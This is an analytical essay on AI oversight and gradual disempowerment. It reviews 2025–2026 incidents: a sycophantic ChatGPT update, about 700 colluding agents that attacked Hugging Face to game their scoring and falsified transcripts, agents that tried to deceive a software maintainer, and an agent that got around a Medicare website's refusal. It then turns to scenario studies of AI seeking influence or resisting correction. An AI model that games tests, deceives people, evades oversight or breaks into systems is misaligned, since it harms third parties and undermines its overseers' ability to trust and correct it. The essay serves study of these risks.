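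OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly measured the wrong things. The new model did well on standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of them named sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI didn't test for it when deciding whether to release a model. The company gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

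The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and ended the episode about five days after it began.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that users, AI experts and former executives were among those who warned about ChatGPT's sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from those the company wanted. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy.

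In tests and through the thumbs buttons, people rewarded single replies that pleased them, but after the launch, people who saw the pattern across many replies objected to it. A company that relied only on the buttons would have kept the update. The complaints worked as a check because they drew on a broader judgment than the one the model had learned to satisfy.

None of these accounts attributes the withdrawal to pressure from a competitor. OpenAI could act within days because it ran every copy of the model itself and still had the old version. The model couldn't resist the rollback, which stopped most of the harm. The flaw was also obvious. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle, and if flattery had risen by only a tenth as much, there might have been no outcry. Even a slight increase would have reached a great many people, since *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement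 on the episode, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

### Agents that joined forces

A more ambitious hope is that AI systems will restrain each other without waiting for people to complain. A large group of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had a chance to do this in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, and many of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

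METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Their main purpose seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it. OpenAI confirmed the figure of 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

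At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a LessWrong forum post about the findings. Its refusal did not stop the 700 others. The agents developed ways to pause or veto one another's actions. These often worked, but the agents used them mostly to keep their joint projects from going wrong. Some agents risked their own test results to gain information for the group.

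OpenAI ran all of these agents, so they were not rivals. They had the same kind of task and the same reason to cheat, since many had received tasks that turned out to be impossible. Most were copies of one model. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes roughly 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to an internal model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes that model as a research prototype the company never intended to release.

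The case therefore gives no direct evidence about whether systems from competing companies would collude, but it does support Salib and Goldstein's decision to treat many copies of one system as a single player. The number of agents is a poor measure of how widely power is spread, because 1,200 agents with one developer and one aim may provide hardly more of a check than a single agent.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Hugging Face did detect the intrusion, which was first flagged by the language models that sort its security alerts, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company then had AI agents analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, and they reconstructed the attack in hours, when this would usually have taken days. The attackers had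 reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the models and data it offers to the public.

Here one company's AI did check another's. It seems to have mattered that the defending system's owner stood to lose from the attack, which fits the earlier point that rivals block actions that hurt them.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own computers. Restrictions meant to prevent misuse had weakened a check, a problem that theories of rival power seldom consider, and another developer's model restored the check. This is an advantage of having many suppliers, although attackers can also use open-weight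 models.

Outside investigators are another kind of check, but in this case they depended on the company they were investigating. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published account. METR took no payment, though it used free computing credits worth about $400,000. It stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that, while editing, it considered the risk that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting investigators in future. The investigation's scope did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

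### A maintainer who refused

People stopped the worst outcome in another incident that month. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records that agents went beyond the exercise in ten of those runs and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21 percent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (about 3 percent).

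In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into publicly used software and to deceive its volunteer maintainer into approving the change. The maintainer refused. Another member of the public, also suspicious, examined the code only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was "narrow, resting on human vigilance".

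The more malicious proposals agents submit, the more likely reviewers are to miss at least one. If reviewers catch 99 percent of them, and each has the same independent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is about 63 percent. Agents can make such attempts with little effort, but each one takes up a reviewer's time. An agent can also learn from a refusal, which would make its later attempts more likely to succeed than this calculation assumes.

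AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that the developers normally use to prevent misuse, so these were not the models as sold to the public. Some runs also contained errors that led the agents to believe they couldn't succeed within the rules, though agents overstepped in some correctly prepared runs too. AISI can't yet tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. The figures therefore show that this behaviour is possible, but not how common it is in ordinary use.

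AISI's security staff noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended every run within an hour. They could do this because they controlled the machines and the agents could not stop them. OpenAI had the same control over GPT-4o. None of these incidents shows what would happen if a system could keep itself running against its operators' wishes.

The Hugging Face incident came closest to testing whether people could still rely on their own records. METR found that about 7 percent of the agent transcripts it evaluated contained entries the agents had falsified. All the falsifications it saw were small, and it did not find that agents had succeeded in rewriting the master copies. But investigations depend on accurate evidence, and these agents worked hard to alter the evidence about themselves.

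Outside checks have also failed. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (4 August 2026) reported that two testing organisations had found further cases from July of models trying to break into other parties' systems and sometimes succeeding.

### A breach that nobody noticed

A check can't work until somebody knows that something has gone wrong. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public files on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The website had refused it access to some information, and the agent found a way past the refusal. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 1 December 2026) uses government documents released in November to reconstruct what happened next.

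| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the website | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
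| 24 September | The prime minister makes it public | 97 |

The government's own systems had not detected the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators would examine why. OpenAI found it only by reviewing old records. The company then took 29 days to tell the agency, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It wrote to the agency's address for tip-offs from the public, where the warning went unread for a day and a half.

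The delay did little damage because the agent had done little. It saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records or kept access to the system. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". An agent that was quietly altering records could have continued for 83 days before the agency received any warning.

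The case also shows a difficulty with legal restraint, which Hanson prefers to relying on good values. Australian law already prohibits breaking into computers, and the government set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone had committed an offence. But the authorities could not act until OpenAI reported its own agent's conduct. A company that expects to be punished for what it reports has a reason to look less carefully, unless it can also be punished for failing to report. The government plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027.

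The breach also shows why known incidents are an uncertain guide to the rest. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Serious misconduct may be extremely rare among them, or the review may have found only a small part of it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Cases become public only when somebody notices them and chooses to disclose them. A slight, steady loss of trust or attention, of the kind that a thousand systems might cause together, would probably not become public as easily as flattery that offends users or attacks that set off alarms.

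### Competition between the developers

Companies can also restrain themselves, and competition affects how willing they are to do so. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in 2023, Anthropic set out the safeguards it would need as its models became more capable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped this promise.

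Anthropic openly cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as reasons for dropping its commitment to pause, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's main argument, that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that promises by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

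The argument has some force. If five equally advanced developers contribute equally to the danger, a pause by one removes at most a fifth of it, and may remove none if the danger comes mainly from whoever is furthest ahead. The company that pauses also loses customers and influence. But all five can reason this way, including those that would do more good by stopping, and if they all do, none pauses. Anthropic also assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic among the leaders, and its competitors presumably believe the same about themselves.

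These are the company's own explanations, and competition may not have been its only motive. The new policy keeps some restraint. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for regular risk reports and outside review, and it has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, which Anthropic kept through four further revisions up to July. Broadly, the company gave up a promise to stop, which would have made it lose ground to its rivals, and took on reporting duties, which put it at much less of a disadvantage.

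Seven months later, in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators based inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that month, in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, that Anthropic had committed to using the evaluators regardless of what other companies did. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the call and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk also voiced support.

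The September calls are consistent with February's reasoning. Both times, Anthropic treated slowing down as something companies must do together, and what it offered to do alone was a form of scrutiny that leaves its speed unchanged. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already suggested that no single company could slow development without help from regulators. If they mean it, the developers are in something like Salib and Goldstein's stag hunt. Public agreement helps to build the trust they need, but it is easy to give, and one large company that declines can undo much of its effect.

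Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did seem to decline. ETV Bharat's September 2026 article *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reported that he had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and had pointed to Meta's delay of one of its own models. The delay shows that a company will sometimes hold back without waiting for its rivals. But a company that releases a faulty model risks its own reputation and customers, so it has a selfish reason to wait. If the whole industry moves too fast, most of the harm falls on other people, and no company gains much by being the only one to slow down.

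## Scenario studies of many moderate systems eroding what people value

A company that would gain nothing by slowing down alone faces the same problem whether it develops AI or merely uses it. Several writers have described how a great many decisions of this kind, most of them sensible for whoever makes them, could leave people with little say over their own future. Their scenarios are reasoned stories, not data, so it helps to take the argument one step at a time:

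1. AI makes institutions better at reaching goals they can measure, faster than it makes people better at judging everything else.
2. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work and consent.
3. AI reduces that need.
4. Competition punishes those who keep people in charge anyway.
5. When people lose influence over one institution, they find it harder to defend their influence over the others, so they don't correct the trend in time.

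The argument doesn't require any AI system to be far stronger than its rivals or to want anything monstrous.

### Getting better at what can be measured

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano compares persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob work out whether he should. A campaign can learn to persuade by trying many messages and keeping those that work. Helping Bob is harder, because no quick measurement shows whether electing Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their real control over resources.

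Organisations already tend to favour goals they can measure. Christiano expects machine learning to strengthen this tendency, because it can search a huge number of strategies for the one that scores best. People now influence the future partly by thinking and talking about what they want, and he fears that this will count for less and less against strategies refined by trial and error.

Overoptimization could happen in many institutions at once. A police force, for example, might use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safer. It might start by catching more burglars, but later find it easier to hide its failures and discourage people from complaining. Investors might own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to do good with the money, while their advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded.

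Christiano expects people to notice and fix such problems for a while. Eventually, fixing them becomes too complicated for people, who hand the work to machines that also need a measurable goal. A city might set up an automated auditor to look for suppressed complaints, but if the city judged the auditor by how many cases it marked as resolved, the auditor could fail in the same way as the police.

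The second half of the post describes a more sudden failure. Some AI systems come to seek influence for its own sake, behave well while that is useful, and stop behaving well when a war or other shock leaves people unable to recover. Carl Shulman, commenting on Christiano's post, warned that its wording could make readers overlook the use of force. AI systems that had replaced armies could use force to achieve their goals, so a failure that starts gradually could still end violently.

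Christiano says his story describes what happens if researchers fail to solve intent alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their users want. It therefore supports the claim that modest flaws in many systems could add up to a disaster, but it doesn't show that systems without those flaws would cause one.

### Does any single system need the wrong goals?

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells stories in which no single person or machine is to blame. In the first, competing firms sell software that helps managers run their companies. The software works so well that it replaces most managers, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies in mining, construction and other industries begin to trade mainly with each other, until they can operate without anyone outside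 their network.

People do well at first, with cheap goods and generous retirement packages for redundant workers. The low prices also make it hard to prove in court that the companies are harming anyone. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

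Critch then changes the details, but every version ends in the same way. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Countries with looser rules then attract more business, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance.

Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends towards the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. For example, if one person wanders off from a group walking to a restaurant, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member. Similarly, correcting one AI system or closing one company might achieve little if competition between companies drives the process. Critch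 thinks people need both to improve individual systems and to reduce the pressure on them. His three versions illustrate the idea but can't show that real economies are this robust, because he chose all three endings.

Some commenters objected that the companies' AI systems must be misaligned in the ordinary way. They argued that a system that truly served its shareholders could automate the company and grow as fast as any rival, but would then use the proceeds as the shareholders wished, and would work hard to get them oxygen if it ran short.

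Critch answered with the example of a board that meets regularly with its AI chief executive to correct its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to stop holding them. The system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would prefer all companies to keep the meetings, but the boards never manage to agree on this.

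In that example, the AI system does what its owner asks throughout, and the failure is in bargaining between the owners. But a capable system that does what its owner asks could also help its owner bargain, by pointing out where the race was heading and drafting an agreement with the other companies. The scenario therefore works only if agreements stay harder to achieve than automation. The ending is also difficult to explain without faulty goals somewhere, because people whose machines still obeyed them would be unlikely to let themselves run out of air. A loss of control over the general direction of society is easier to explain, since it requires only that many owners each hand over a little more control than they would like.

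### Why institutions serve people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could gradually lose influence even if every AI system follows its local instructions. They describe two ways people keep institutions responsive to them. People act deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and institutions also need human labour and thought to function. Kulveit and colleagues consider this dependence at least as important as deliberate action and harder to notice, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

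People can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by providing it. The customers have money mainly because somebody needs their work too. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, and pay for labour has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. If AI did most of the work, most of that pay would stop, and people would lose much of their power to decide what the economy produces.

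States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This need gave governments a reason to educate their people and extend political rights, and it leaves police officers able to refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments that get most of their revenue from oil depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to have a similar effect, and also to replace the officials and soldiers whom even an oil-rich dictator needs.

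Culture depends on people to pass ideas on. A harmful idea can spread widely, but one that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them. AI systems that create and spread ideas themselves would weaken this limit. An early, mostly harmless case is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users' posts and news stories about it became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

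The comparison with oil states is the closest thing to evidence for this part of the argument, but it has exceptions. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Retired people do little paid work, yet many governments spend heavily on them because they vote and because most workers expect to retire. Political rights can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs, at least while they live among people whose labour is still needed.

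### Losing ground while growing richer

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but lose their share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they may be unable to meet even their basic needs.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People grow richer but control a shrinking share of resources | People struggle to afford food, land or energy in a booming economy |
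| Culture | Human art flourishes, but AI systems make and select most of what people see | AI systems spread ideas that people can't follow or that harm them |
| State | Services improve and elections continue, but votes change little | The state treats people as a risk to manage, under laws they can't understand |

They compare the relative kind to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Their artists have better tools and larger audiences than before, and in some ways the cultures are more vibrant than ever, but they have little influence over the surrounding states.

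Someone with modest wants might accept relative disempowerment if it were stable. One reason to doubt its stability is that some goods, such as land, are in fixed supply, so a falling share of income can leave people with less of them even as their income grows. Suppose people receive all of an economy's income, 100 units. The economy then grows to 2,000 units and their share falls to 10 percent, so their income doubles to 200. If every buyer, whether a person or an AI-run company, spends the same fraction of its income on land, people can then afford only a tenth of the land.

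Rising wages wouldn't rule this out. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow while AI automates the first tasks, because people become more productive at the rest. Wages then collapse some time before AI can do every task.

Few of these writers put numbers on the danger. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of an additional 50 percent chance that humanity gradually cedes control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. The estimate is a personal judgment and cannot be calculated from the scenarios.

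### How losses could reinforce each other

People often rely on one institution to restrain another, as when governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues point out that institutions' influence on one another can also do harm. For decades, for example, tobacco companies used their money to influence laws and attitudes to smoking.

A remedy in one area may create a weakness in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income to replace lost wages. People can still buy what they need, but they now depend on a state that no longer relies on their taxes. If they respond by making the state more democratic, it becomes more exposed to AI's influence on public opinion.

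A simple calculation shows why the strength of these connections matters. Let x be how many points of influence, out of 100, people lose in each of the three systems. Automation directly costs them d points in each, and every point lost in one system costs another k points in each of the other two. Then

x = d + 2kx, which gives x = d / (1 − 2k).

If d is 10 and the systems are unconnected, people lose 10 points in each. If k is 0.25, they lose 20, and if k is 0.4, they lose 50. Once k reaches 0.5, each loss causes further losses at least as large in total, and the losses continue until people have no influence left. Nobody has measured k for real institutions. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think k is above zero, but the catastrophic version of their argument holds only if k is large.

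### What competition preserves

Even if many people wanted to keep control, those who gave it up might outcompete them. Kulveit and colleagues cite research on states which concludes that, under competition, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people." If the same holds among AI systems, it matters which values help a system win.

In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025, Beren Millidge was more hopeful than most about this. The usual fear is that AI systems will multiply until they have barely enough resources to survive, and that any system that spends resources on something other than growth will then lose out. Millidge pointed out that plankton already live under such pressure, in an ocean with few places to hide, and have not become a single species. When one species grows common, others gain by evolving ways to counter it, which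 reduces its advantage.

Diversity alone isn't worth much to people, since a billion kinds of plankton presumably value nothing. But Millidge also argued that human values themselves came from competition. Cooperative groups defeat uncooperative ones, so evolution favoured affection, friendship and the anger that makes people punish cheats. Curiosity and play help animals explore. Many mammals have similar drives, which suggests to him that a society of competing AI systems might develop values we would recognise. Yudkowsky, by contrast, regards human boredom as a quirk that most possible minds would lack.

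Millidge expects cooperative values to develop only under certain conditions. The agents must have roughly equal power, gain from dealing with each other, and remember how others have treated them. They must also be unable to calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them.

The last condition is the least obvious. Suppose a thief gains 1 if nobody notices the theft and loses 10 if somebody does, which happens one time in five. An agent that can't tell these cases apart in advance would lose an average of 1.2 per theft, so it does best never to steal. A cleverer agent that can tell them apart steals only in the four safe cases out of five and gains an average of 0.8 per opportunity. Honesty as a firm rule therefore suits agents of limited intelligence, and very capable AI systems might have no use for it.

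AI systems might not meet the other conditions either. One could become much stronger than the rest, although, as Millidge notes, a system more powerful than any rival may still be weaker than all of them together. Single-minded systems would also have little to trade. On the other hand, if AI systems could read each other's thoughts, they might prevent cheating almost entirely. They would then cooperate very well, but would no longer need many of the values that people developed to keep each other honest.

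Readers of the talk raised a more basic objection, that acting like a friend because it is useful is different from caring about a friend. People drop a useful habit as soon as it stops helping them, and an AI system could drop its allies as easily. In what appears to be his reply, Millidge agreed that competition doesn't always produce goodness and that cooperation among AIs might leave humans out.

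Competition thus seems more likely to preserve trustworthiness among equals than kindness towards the weak. It may not even preserve consciousness. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, used the phrase "a Disneyland with no children" for a civilisation that keeps growing after it has eliminated conscious experience.

Competition could also stop shaping values. A sufficiently capable agent with any goal could imitate whatever strategy wins, gather resources, and spend them on its goal later. The future would then depend on the values AI systems started with. However, a growing agent must create copies and successors, and checking that they share its values takes time. An agent that accepts almost any successor can skip the checks.

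How much this matters depends on how much checking slows an agent's growth. If a careless agent and a careful one start with equal resources, and the careless one grows by 12 percent a year while the careful one grows by 10 percent, the careful one holds only 14 percent of their combined resources after a century. If checking slows growth by a tenth of a percentage point instead of two points, the careful one holds about 48 percent.

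This kind of selection would work against a paperclip maximizer, which must ensure that every successor has exactly the same goal. It would therefore weaken the case for multipolar value fragility, which assumes that each agent settles on a goal. But it would work equally against an AI system that tried to stay faithful to human values through many generations of successors. Millidge recommends making as many AI systems as possible well aligned, even if imperfectly and in different ways, because systems with overlapping values would have reason to unite against one that threatened them all.

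### Would people let it happen?

The most natural objection is that people would notice this erosion and stop it, since they own the companies, elect the governments and buy the products. When a ChatGPT update began flattering users in 2025, their complaints helped get it withdrawn within days.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, develops this objection using history and sociology. Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat the public as onlookers. Yet English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters have demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled, which may help them to organise.

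Disempowerment is also unlikely to proceed at the same speed in every country. Jedlička thinks the European Union's labour protections and social insurance may soften the shock, and that the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI. Fear of advanced AI might also cause an upheaval before the technology arrives and change how it develops, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity". A widely believed prediction of disempowerment could therefore help prevent it.

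This is a strong objection to how smoothly the scenarios unfold. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss regulation, taxes and cultural resistance, but mainly as temporary measures that competition will weaken, and they say little about how open conflict might change the outcome. The historical examples are weaker evidence that resistance would succeed. By Jedlička's own account, the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and AI would reduce that need. People might also resist one another, since Jedlička expects some to defend the AI companies they depend on for a living or the AI companions they have become attached to.

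Owning capital may also not be enough to keep power, since the English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with great wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Voters in a country that restrains AI may watch it fall behind countries that don't, as in Critch's third story. Customers may see no particular moment when things go wrong. Christiano expects that people will be getting richer for some time, and that well-informed people will disagree in good faith about whether the world is improving.

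People may also notice the changes too late. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said that once people have built a collective system much more powerful than themselves, they will eventually be unable to undo the changes, because by then AI systems will be doing almost everything in the world and won't want people to undo them.

A small change to the earlier calculation shows that both sides can be right at different times. Suppose k is 0.5, so that losses would otherwise continue without limit, but people who resist win back b points for every point lost. If d is 10 and b is always 0.5, losses stop at 20 points. But suppose resistance depends on the influence people still have, so that b = 0.5(1 − x/100). The loss then settles at about 28 points if d is 10, but if d is 13 it grows until people have lost everything.

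The numbers are invented, but the sudden change comes from an assumption both sides could accept, that people with less influence are less able to resist. Jedlička's mechanisms would work best early, while employers still need workers and governments still need taxpayers. Jedlička also concedes that some paths may end in disempowerment and that a long quiet period might come before any revolt. If that period lasted too long, the revolt might fail.

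### Trends that would tell the two sides apart

Economic growth can't settle the argument, because both sides expect it, and rising wages or satisfied customers are nearly as uninformative at first. Kulveit and colleagues suggest more useful measures, such as AI's share of the economy (counted separately from labour and capital), how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how many major business decisions they make. Combined with Jedlička's mechanisms, these lead to different predictions:

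| Trend | If influence is eroding | If people are correcting course |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions and spending without human approval | Keep rising even after serious failures | Fall or level off after failures |
| Strikes and protests over AI | Win less as automation spreads | Keep winning lasting concessions |
| Countries with strict rules | Loosen them or lose importance | Keep them, and other countries copy them |
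| States funded mainly by taxes on AI | Pay less attention to voters | Remain as responsive as before |
| Harmful uses of AI that the public rejects | Become slower and harder to end | End about as quickly as before |

The last row is the most direct test of whether people can still correct mistakes. One withdrawn chatbot update is weak evidence that they can. A society removing AI from something profitable that many people relied on would be stronger evidence. Anthropic's 2026 decision to drop its promise to pause, partly because of competition, fits the pessimistic column better, but it is also weak evidence because it is one company's policy.

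Any of these measures could become misleading if used as a target. For example, a company could require a manager to approve every AI decision, and the manager could approve them all without reading them. The count of unsupervised decisions would fall, but human influence would not rise. How often people reject a system's recommendation, and what happens when they do, would be a better measure of that influence.

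If the ability to reverse course disappears only after people have become dependent on AI, institutions that rely on ordinary statistics may notice too late. They could find out earlier by running drills without AI. A tax office or a hospital, for example, might turn off its AI systems for a week each year. If each drill went worse than the last, managers would learn that they were losing the ability to work without the systems, and would learn it while they could still retrain their staff.
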